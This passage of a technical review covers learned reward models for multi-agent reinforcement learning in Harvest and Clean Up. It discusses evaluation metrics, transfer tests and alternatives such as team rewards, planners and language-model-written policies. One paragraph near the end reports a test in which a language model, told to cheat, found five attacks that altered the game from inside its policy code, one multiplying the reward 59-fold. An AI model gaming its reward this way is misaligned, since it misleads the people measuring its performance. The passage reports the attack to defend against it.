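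The test of PPAC used five rewards ranked by quality in advance. The two tasks were a gridworld, in which an agent has to find a key and open a door, and HalfCheetah. The table compares PPAC with Trajectory Alignment Consistency (TAC), a 2025 measure based on pairwise preferences.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, door | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
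| True reward, reshaped without changing the best policy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (door) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

Rewards that would lead agents to pursue an unrelated goal received the maximum TAC score, while their PPAC scores distinguished them from the true reward. A constant reward scored −0.94, which is odd because it contains no information about quality. The score is probably so low because better policies open the door sooner and so collect the constant for fewer steps.

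Wang and colleagues caution that a high PPAC shows only that the model is adequate for the kinds of behaviour in the data. PPAC also assumes a single agent and an expert, so it doesn't transfer directly to Harvest. But a designer with a social metric can skip the first three steps, because groups saved at different stages of training already have known values of φ. The designer then only has to rank those groups by predicted reward and compute the correlation.

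That correlation can hide the error that matters most, which is predicting the highest reward for the worst behaviour. If the model makes this error but orders the other 19 groups correctly, the correlation across all 20 is still 0.71. A reward of 1 per apple would also get a perfect correlation when φ is efficiency. So the designer should look at the top of the ranking separately and still do the check with one greedy agent.

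### New maps, regrowth rates and group sizes

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to 1,812 comparisons collected from 50 people about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They then tested each learned reward on 100 other grids with different sizes and layouts but the same true reward function. On every grid, they calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward instead of training an agent, so unstable training could not affect the result.

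Their main aim was to compare two models of how people choose between clips. In the usual model, people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, while in the alternative they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that its actions were closer to the best possible ones. On the original grid, the regret model had a significant advantage at four of the five dataset sizes. On the 100 new grids, the difference was not significant at any of seven sizes, although the usual model failed about twice as often at two of them. A model's advantage in the environment where the data were collected may therefore shrink in other environments.

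Transfer was easier in this study than it would be in Harvest. The learned reward was a weighted sum of six given features, such as coins and road surfaces, and a coin was worth the same on every grid. In Harvest, φ can stay the same while the per-step reward that best serves it changes with the rules. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe a version of the game with different regrowth odds from those of Perolat and colleagues:

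| Apples nearby | Chance per step, Perolat and colleagues | Chance per step, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Under the rules of Perolat and colleagues, apples regrow on a bare spot equally fast whether one or two apples are nearby. A reward model trained under those rules is unlikely to learn to penalise an agent for reducing two nearby apples to one. In Melting Pot, the same act cuts the chance of regrowth to a fifth of what it was.

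A change in group size may be less of a problem. If an orchard can sustain 100 apples per episode, five agents can take 20 each but ten agents can take only 10 each, so a reward based on a personal allowance would fail in the larger group. MARP's reward model has no record of what an agent has eaten, so its reward has to depend on cues such as how many apples are in view. A rule like "don't eat lone apples" could still work with ten agents, though more competition might make tagging a bigger part of the problem.

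Changing when episodes end is riskier, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at each step. Knox and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the pairs in which a clip ended early. The policy from the usual preference model then scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal, while the policy from the regret model still scored 0.999. A reward fitted to fixed-length Harvest episodes should therefore not be used directly in a version that ends when agents eat the last apple.

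Caftory and colleagues criticise hand-written rewards for being tied to one environment, population size or pattern of behaviour. Their own reward models may have the same weakness.

### Unfamiliar and selfish co-players

Melting Pot tests how well trained agents perform with unfamiliar agents. It has more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios, each of which combines a game with a background population of bots. Designers can train the agents under test, called the focal population, in the game by any method and for any length of time, but never with those bots. No agent learns during the test, and the score is the average reward of the focal agents only.

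In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join them. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents often have to adapt to the bots' behaviour. Two of the scenarios for Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from the section on training, show why unconditional cooperation isn't enough. In one, three bots that never clean join four focal agents, who have to do all the cleaning. In the other, the bots always clean and rarely eat, so the focal agents should just eat. A reward for cleaning would help in the first scenario, but it would lead the focal agents to waste time in the second.

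Agapiou and colleagues tested several standard algorithms, with three training runs per game. Some agents trained on their own reward and others on a reward shared by the group. Agents with a shared reward did worse on average across the suite, but they did best in two versions of Harvest, and in Clean Up only they learned to do significantly better than random agents. This is evidence that agents with a shared reward can cope with unfamiliar players in Harvest. It is indirect because it concerns policies, and the shared reward came from the game rather than a learned model.

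The published scores run from 0 for the worst agent in a scenario to 1 for the best, with a random agent and an "exploiter" trained directly against the bots as reference points. In some scenarios, including one in a version of Harvest with closed rooms, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which can make the other scores look better than they are.

Whether restraint is worthwhile among selfish players also depends on whose harvest is counted. Eating the apple from the first section gives the eater one apple now but reduces the orchard's later harvest by three. Suppose four focal agents and one greedy stranger each get an equal share of later apples, and the stranger takes a spared apple with probability $q$. Sparing the apple is better for the whole group as long as $q$ is below 1. For the focal agents, eating it changes their total by $1-0.8\times3=-1.4$ and sparing it changes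 their total by $-2.4q$ on average, so they do better to eat it once $q$ exceeds 0.58.

A reward model that perfectly promotes total harvest could therefore get a poor Melting Pot score, because its agents let background players share the harvest. The designer should report φ for all players as well as the focal agents' own return. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring the background players' return and how equally they share it. This would reveal whether a focal group gets a high return by tagging every background player out of the game.

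### A test plan for Harvest

The following plan tests the reward model in its original setting and then changes one condition at a time.

1. Fit five reward models in the standard game with five agents, each from a different random seed, and freeze them. Save the groups at several stages of training, along with some early episodes.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on episodes from the other four runs, its ranking of the saved groups, and its predicted reward for one greedy agent in a restrained group.
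3. Train five new groups from scratch on each frozen model, on the same map. Record φ and the predicted reward throughout, and report the final φ as well as the best.
4. Repeat the retraining under four changes, made separately: a new map, Melting Pot's regrowth odds, ten agents instead of five, and one selfish player with a fixed policy among the five.
5. Under each change, also fit five new reward models with the same settings and number of episodes, freeze them, and train new groups on those. Train five more groups on their own apples alone. In the last condition, the selfish player stays in every group.

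If a new group does badly in step 3, the designer can score both it and the original group with the frozen model. If the predicted total is higher for the new group, the reward is wrong. If it is lower, either training failed or the learned reward still contains a social dilemma, and the check with one greedy agent helps to distinguish these two cases.

For each change, the result is the share of the possible improvement that the old model achieves:

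$$\text{transfer}=\frac{\phi_{\text{frozen}}-\phi_{\text{selfish}}}{\phi_{\text{refitted}}-\phi_{\text{selfish}}}.$$

If selfish groups score 100, groups trained on the frozen model 250 and groups trained on the refitted model 300, transfer is 0.75. The ratio is unreliable when groups trained on the refitted model score only slightly higher than selfish groups. This is likely at the small group sizes where Willis and colleagues' selfish agents did well, so the plan increases the group size.

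Running the original agents in each changed game without further training tests their policies separately from the reward model and takes little extra time. If they do badly but new agents trained with the frozen reward model do well, the learned reward transfers to the changed game even though the original policies don't.

Groups trained on the same reward model share its errors, so the designer should average the results for each reward model and treat the five averages as the independent observations. The full plan takes 270 training runs, or 90 if each reward model is used to train one new group instead of five. In the full plan, the designer should start with the 30 runs in the original setting. If the new groups over-harvest there, the designer has no working reward to transfer and can skip the other 240 runs.

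## Choosing between pairwise comparisons and other ways to reward a group

An oracle that compares episodes by total harvest has to count the apples in each one first. If one episode yields 300 apples and another 200, the comparison records only that the first was better, and the reward model has to recover the discarded information from thousands of other comparisons. This is the most serious objection to MARP when the social metric φ is a formula, because a designer could instead use the value of φ itself in at least three ways.

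| Use of φ | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay it to every agent | φ for every training episode | Each agent's reward includes everyone else's luck |
| Fit a reward model to it by regression | Scores whose spacing means something | Extreme scores dominate, and some goals are not sums of per-step rewards |
| Split it over steps and agents | A model that sees all agents' histories | Many splits fit the same score |
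| Compare pairs of episodes | A reliable order | The size of each difference is lost, and the scale of the reward stays open |

### Paying the metric to the whole group

A team reward gives every agent the same φ and needs no reward model, but it is noisy. Suppose five agents' harvests vary independently from episode to episode, each with a standard deviation of 10 apples. An agent that tries a slightly better route must detect the gain against a standard deviation of 10 if it is rewarded for its own harvest, or 22 if it is rewarded for the total. The number of episodes it needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the team reward takes five times as many, or twelve times as many in a group of twelve. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, also warn that rewarding an agent for others' payoffs may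 slow learning when it barely affects those payoffs, though they did not measure the effect.

In Harvest, agents strongly affect one another, which makes the noise in a team reward easier to accept. Suppose a greedy agent gains 4 extra apples but reduces the group's total by 10. The effect on the agent's own reward is 4 against noise of 10, and the effect on the team reward is 10 against noise of 22. The two signals are about equally clear, but only the team reward discourages greed. This fits the large gain that Guo and colleagues got from a common reward in Harvest.

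*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, first presented in 2022, found a smaller benefit with two agents. Efficiency in Harvest was 0.58 when each agent received the average of both agents' rewards and 0.49 for selfish agents, but this comparison used a single random seed. In Clean Up, the shared reward raised efficiency from 0.12 to 0.18, and one agent did essentially all the cleaning in all ten runs.

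A common goal also doesn't guarantee that agents coordinate. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested a game in which five players choose how much effort to put into a project, and the lowest effort determines its success. The players coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all of them cared about the group's average payoff and the reward for success was high. Agents trained with a reward model that perfectly reproduced the group's goal would face the same difficulty.

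Delayed rewards are a separate problem. With MARP's discount factor of 0.99, an agent at step 1 values a reward at step 1,000 at only 0.00004 of its full amount. The designer can avoid most of this delay by rewarding agents at every step with the change in φ, as the common reward does for total harvest.

The same trick works for total harvest multiplied by equality, if the program keeps a running count of what each agent has eaten. In a group of five, the formula in the section on metrics implies that every agent should receive a reward of 1.8 when the agent that has eaten the least eats an apple. The reward falls to 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 for each next agent in the ranking, up to the one that has eaten the most, as long as the apple doesn't change the ranking. These rewards add up to the metric over the episode, so they give an exact per-step team reward that would be a natural choice for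 the control that MARP's experiments lack. However, the agents don't see the counts, so the rewards would look partly random to them. Eating the last apple in a patch would also still bring an immediate reward, and the agents would have to discover the later losses themselves.

### Fitting a reward model to the score

Regression keeps the reward model but replaces verdicts with scores. For an episode $\omega$, the loss is

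$$L=\Big(\sum_{(o,a)\in\omega}\hat r(o,a)-\phi(\omega)\Big)^2,$$

where the sum covers all agents and steps. This fixes two things that comparisons leave open. The total has to match φ, so the scale of the rewards can't drift, and neither can the constant added at each step. The model also learns how far apart outcomes are, and not only their order.

Verdicts discard the size of each difference, which can make them less efficient. If two groups differ only slightly and the noise in their score differences is normally distributed, finding the better group takes about 1.6 times as many independent pairs with verdicts as with the differences themselves. This is a modest burden when a program can label pairs with very little computation. If extreme scores are common, verdicts can be more efficient, because one collapsed orchard can distort an average but counts as only one lost comparison.

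Regression doesn't help with goals that per-step rewards can't express. If two episodes have the same observations and actions but equality scores of 1 and 0.5, the model's best prediction for both is the average, 0.75.

The two losses can also complement each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one language model with two outputs, one from comparisons of chatbot responses and the other by regression on scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. They optimised chatbots against this reward model, using prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. When they trained the two outputs as separate models and averaged the results, the weaker regression model lowered the average's performance in one of the two tests. Joint training beat all the baselines in both tests, even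 when only the comparison output supplied the reward.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared network learns finer distinctions from the scores than it can from verdicts. In Harvest, a designer could compare episodes by the composite goal and train the same network to predict efficiency, equality and peace separately. The benefit may be smaller there, because the verdicts and the scores would come from the same few numbers, whereas the chatbot scores added new human judgments.

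### Splitting the score over steps and agents

Return decomposition turns one score for an episode into rewards for individual steps. The regression above is its simplest form. A more flexible form trains a model to predict the final φ from the episode so far, and uses the change in that prediction as the reward. If the model predicts 250 apples and an agent then eats the last apple in a patch, the prediction might fall to 240, giving a reward of −10 at that step. An accurate prediction falls when the damage happens, not when an agent later sees the empty patch. The model can also handle equality, because its input can include every agent's harvest so far.

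This still doesn't identify the agent responsible. The designer can do that by using the model to predict the outcome if one agent had stood still while the others acted as they did. If the prediction is 250, the −10 is due to that agent. This comparison removes much of the noise that other agents add to a team reward. With five agents and 1,000 steps, making it in the game itself would require 5,000 partial replays of an episode. A learned model needs much less computation, but its predictions must be accurate for actions the agents may never have taken. They also depend on the agents continuing to behave as they did in the training data, so they become outdated as the policies change.

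### What comparisons offer in return

The spacing of the scores affects regression but not equally weighted comparisons. If the metric is Nash welfare, computed as a product, five agents who eat 10 apples each score 100,000, and five who eat 20 each score 3.2 million. A regression on these scores would mostly fit the highest-scoring episodes. Comparisons suit a designer who trusts a metric to rank outcomes but has no reason to think that a score twice as high is twice as good.

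The second advantage is that people can do the judging. The loss function uses a person's verdict in the same form as a program's, so a designer could start with comparisons by total harvest and later add human verdicts on pairs where the formula seems wrong. Human judgments can't be added to a team reward this way, because someone would have to score every training episode.

MARP's gap weights remove the first advantage, and unlike regression, they don't determine the scale of the reward. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger with equal weights than with the gap weights that Caftory and colleagues tested.

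### Social preferences written by hand

A designer can also leave φ out of training and build concern for others into each agent's reward. The best-known example is inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues applied to these games in 2018. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give its reward as

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0),$$

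where $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The weight $\alpha$ penalises being behind and $\beta$ penalises being ahead. If one of five agents has a total of 10, the others have 4, and both weights are 0.5, the leader loses 3 at that step and each of the others loses 0.75.

Agents penalized for being ahead have a reason to share the work in Clean Up, while agents penalized for being behind have a reason to attack whoever leads. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, where a hit with the beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average return was −1,935.

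*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines concern for others' rewards with a preference for equal ones:

$$u_i=\Big(\sum_j w_j R_j^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $R_j$ is the discounted reward that agent $j$ collects from that point on. This is the family of welfare functions from the section on metrics, with unequal weights. In the two-agent experiments, each agent gave its own rewards a weight of 0.3 and its partner's 0.7. Efficiency reached 0.72 in Harvest, compared with 0.43 for inequity aversion and 0.58 for the shared average. In Clean Up it reached 0.31, and both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. The extra concern for equality made little difference in Harvest unless it was extreme.

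Both methods require agents to know one another's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues removed this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies that model to those of the other agents, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. It can use these estimates to add a social preference to its reward or to adjust how strongly it reinforces each action.

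The settings were chosen on three random seeds and tested on eight new ones. In Clean Up with five agents, a group that cared about others' true rewards collected the most apples (1,530), but its poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents using their own estimates of those rewards collected about 12% fewer apples and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. In Harvest, the best agents with estimated rewards collected twice as many apples as plain PPO agents. Agents with access to true rewards collected even more, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent.

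The method has limits when agents differ or can't see the whole map. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, no method gave them more apples. When agents saw only part of the map, putting inequity aversion in the reward stopped working, but the version that adjusts reinforcement still worked.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that which method won depended on the metric. Across their Clean Up settings, choosing by total return favoured true rewards, while choosing by Nash welfare favoured estimates. So even when agents have hand-written preferences, the designer still needs φ to choose the weights, and has to train groups to find out what each choice of weights does.

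### Evolving the reward and planning incentives

An evolutionary algorithm can search for those weights automatically. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) gave agents an extra reward, which a small neural network computed from how well each of the five players had recently done. The algorithm evolved a population of 50 policies and a separate population of reward networks. In each episode, five policies played with the same reward network. The algorithm selected policies by their own returns and reward networks by the whole group's return.

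Without a reward network, groups earned about 0 in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest. Individual agents' own networks, selected based on those agents' returns, helped only a little in Harvest and not at all in Clean Up under random matching. Shared networks performed as well as hand-written inequity aversion in both games.

Evolving a reward is the closest alternative to MARP, since it also learns a reward from a group score. MARP's loss measures whether the reward ranks past episodes correctly, so a reward of 1 per apple can do well when the metric is total harvest. Evolution instead scores a reward by how well groups do when they train on it, which weeds out rewards that produce greedy agents. This takes a lot of computation, because each candidate needs long training before its score is meaningful. The evolved networks had just 14 parameters, and searching this way over a network that reads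 a view of the map would be much harder. Wang and colleagues tried only total return as the goal, although the procedure could use another metric.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, put the incentives in the hands of a separate planner, a program that watches the players and gives them extra rewards or penalties. The planner anticipates how each player will learn. If $\theta_p$ and $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the planner and player $i$, its update is approximately

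$$\Delta\theta_p\;\propto\;\sum_i \eta_i\,(\nabla_p\nabla_i V_i^{p})^{\top}\,\nabla_i V.$$

Here $\nabla_i V$ is the change in player $i$'s policy that would most increase the group's total reward $V$. The other factor measures how the planner's payments $V_i^p$ would alter the player's next update, and $\eta_i$ is the player's learning rate. The planner therefore adjusts its payments so that the players' own learning increases the total.

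The tests used two-player games with one choice each, repeated over 4,000 episodes. The table shows how often both players cooperated at the end, averaged over ten runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner that only redistributes | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| 4,000 episodes after removing the planner | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

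The redistributing planner takes from one player whatever it pays the other, like a tax. Cooperation fully survived the planner's removal only in Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by abandoning a cooperative partner. In Harvest, agents can gain that way, so if they went back to being rewarded only for their own apples, they would probably become greedy again, whether a planner or a reward model had taught them restraint. Baumann and colleagues also point out that a planner with no spending limit could pay each player the sum of the others' rewards. This amounts to a team reward, the obvious baseline for any learned planner.

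### Learning policies directly from comparisons

O-MAPL, the method of Bui and colleagues, learns from recorded play only, without a separate reward model. Its main quantity is $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of taking the joint action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the corresponding value of the state. The reward that these values imply is

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. O-MAPL puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of $\hat r$, so the comparisons train $Q$ directly. Each agent then imitates the recorded actions, with a weight of $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$, which is larger for actions that turned out better than the state's usual value.

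Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 StarCraft battles, with 2,000 labelled pairs per dataset. When the labels came from a rule based on the quality of the recorded teams, O-MAPL's average win rate was 35.1%, compared with 24.4% for a two-phase method that first fitted a reward model, and O-MAPL was ahead in all 19 battles. A simpler version that adds up the agents' values reached 32.5%, so most of the gain over the two-phase method came without O-MAPL's more elaborate way of combining them.

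However, the two-phase method was a weak baseline, since plain imitation of the preferred episodes had a slightly higher win rate, 25.8%. All the tasks were cooperative, and Bui and colleagues expect that games with conflicting interests would need different methods. O-MAPL also gives the designer no separate reward model to inspect, freeze or give to new agents.

### Language models that write the policies

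A designer can ask a language model to write the agents' policy as a program instead of training the agents. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write Python code for ten agents, ran the code, reported the results and asked for a better version three times. The feedback included only the average reward in some runs, while in others it also included efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each.

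| Game and language model | Efficiency, reward only | Efficiency, reward and metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

Gallego attributes the difference between the games to ambiguity in the average reward. In Clean Up, a low reward can mean that too few agents clean or that too many do. Low sustainability suggests too few, and low equality suggests too many. Gathering, in which agents collect apples that always regrow, has no such ambiguity. The explanation is plausible, but each figure is based on only three independent runs, and the ranges for Gemini in Clean Up overlap (1.16 to 2.57 and 1.44 to 3.49).

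These programs avoid much of the dilemma that arises in MARP. All ten agents ran the same code, so no agent could gain by defecting alone, and the instruction to maximise the average reward amounted to a team reward. The programs could also read the full state of the game. The prompt presented the social metrics as background and not as goals, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can be steered towards equality or peace.

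In a separate test, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat. It found five attacks that altered the game from inside the policy code, one of which multiplied the reward by 59. The attacks also improved the measured social metrics. A designer using this approach therefore has to keep the program that computes φ out of reach of the code it evaluates.

### Which method to try first

The first five rows of the table help a designer choose a training signal. The other rows help the designer adapt that choice to the agents and to any later use of the reward. Much of this advice is inference, because no experiment has compared these methods in the same version of Harvest.

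| Situation | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The metric can be updated at every step, like total harvest | Team reward, paid as the metric changes | Free riding, and slow learning in large groups |
| The metric is known only after the episode, like resilience, and its spacing is meaningful | Regression or return decomposition, with all agents' histories as input | A few extreme scores dominate |
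| The metric is computable, but only its order is trustworthy | Comparisons with equal weights | The scale of the reward can drift |
| There is no formula, but the judge is reliable | Comparisons of whole episodes | The cost of labels |
| There is no formula, and the judge is noisy | Repeated verdicts and soft labels | Repetition doesn't remove consistent errors |
| Agents have the same abilities and interests | One shared reward model | All agents exploit the same error |
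| Agents have different roles | A reward model for each role | Less data for each model |
| Agents value the same outcome differently | A metric that uses each agent's own values | Agents may misreport their values |
| New agents will train on the reward | A reward model that needs only local observations, with a retraining test | It may fail under new rules |
| Nobody will reuse the reward | Team reward or a hand-written social preference | The weights need tuning |
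| Only recorded play of a cooperative task is available | O-MAPL | The records may lack important behaviour |
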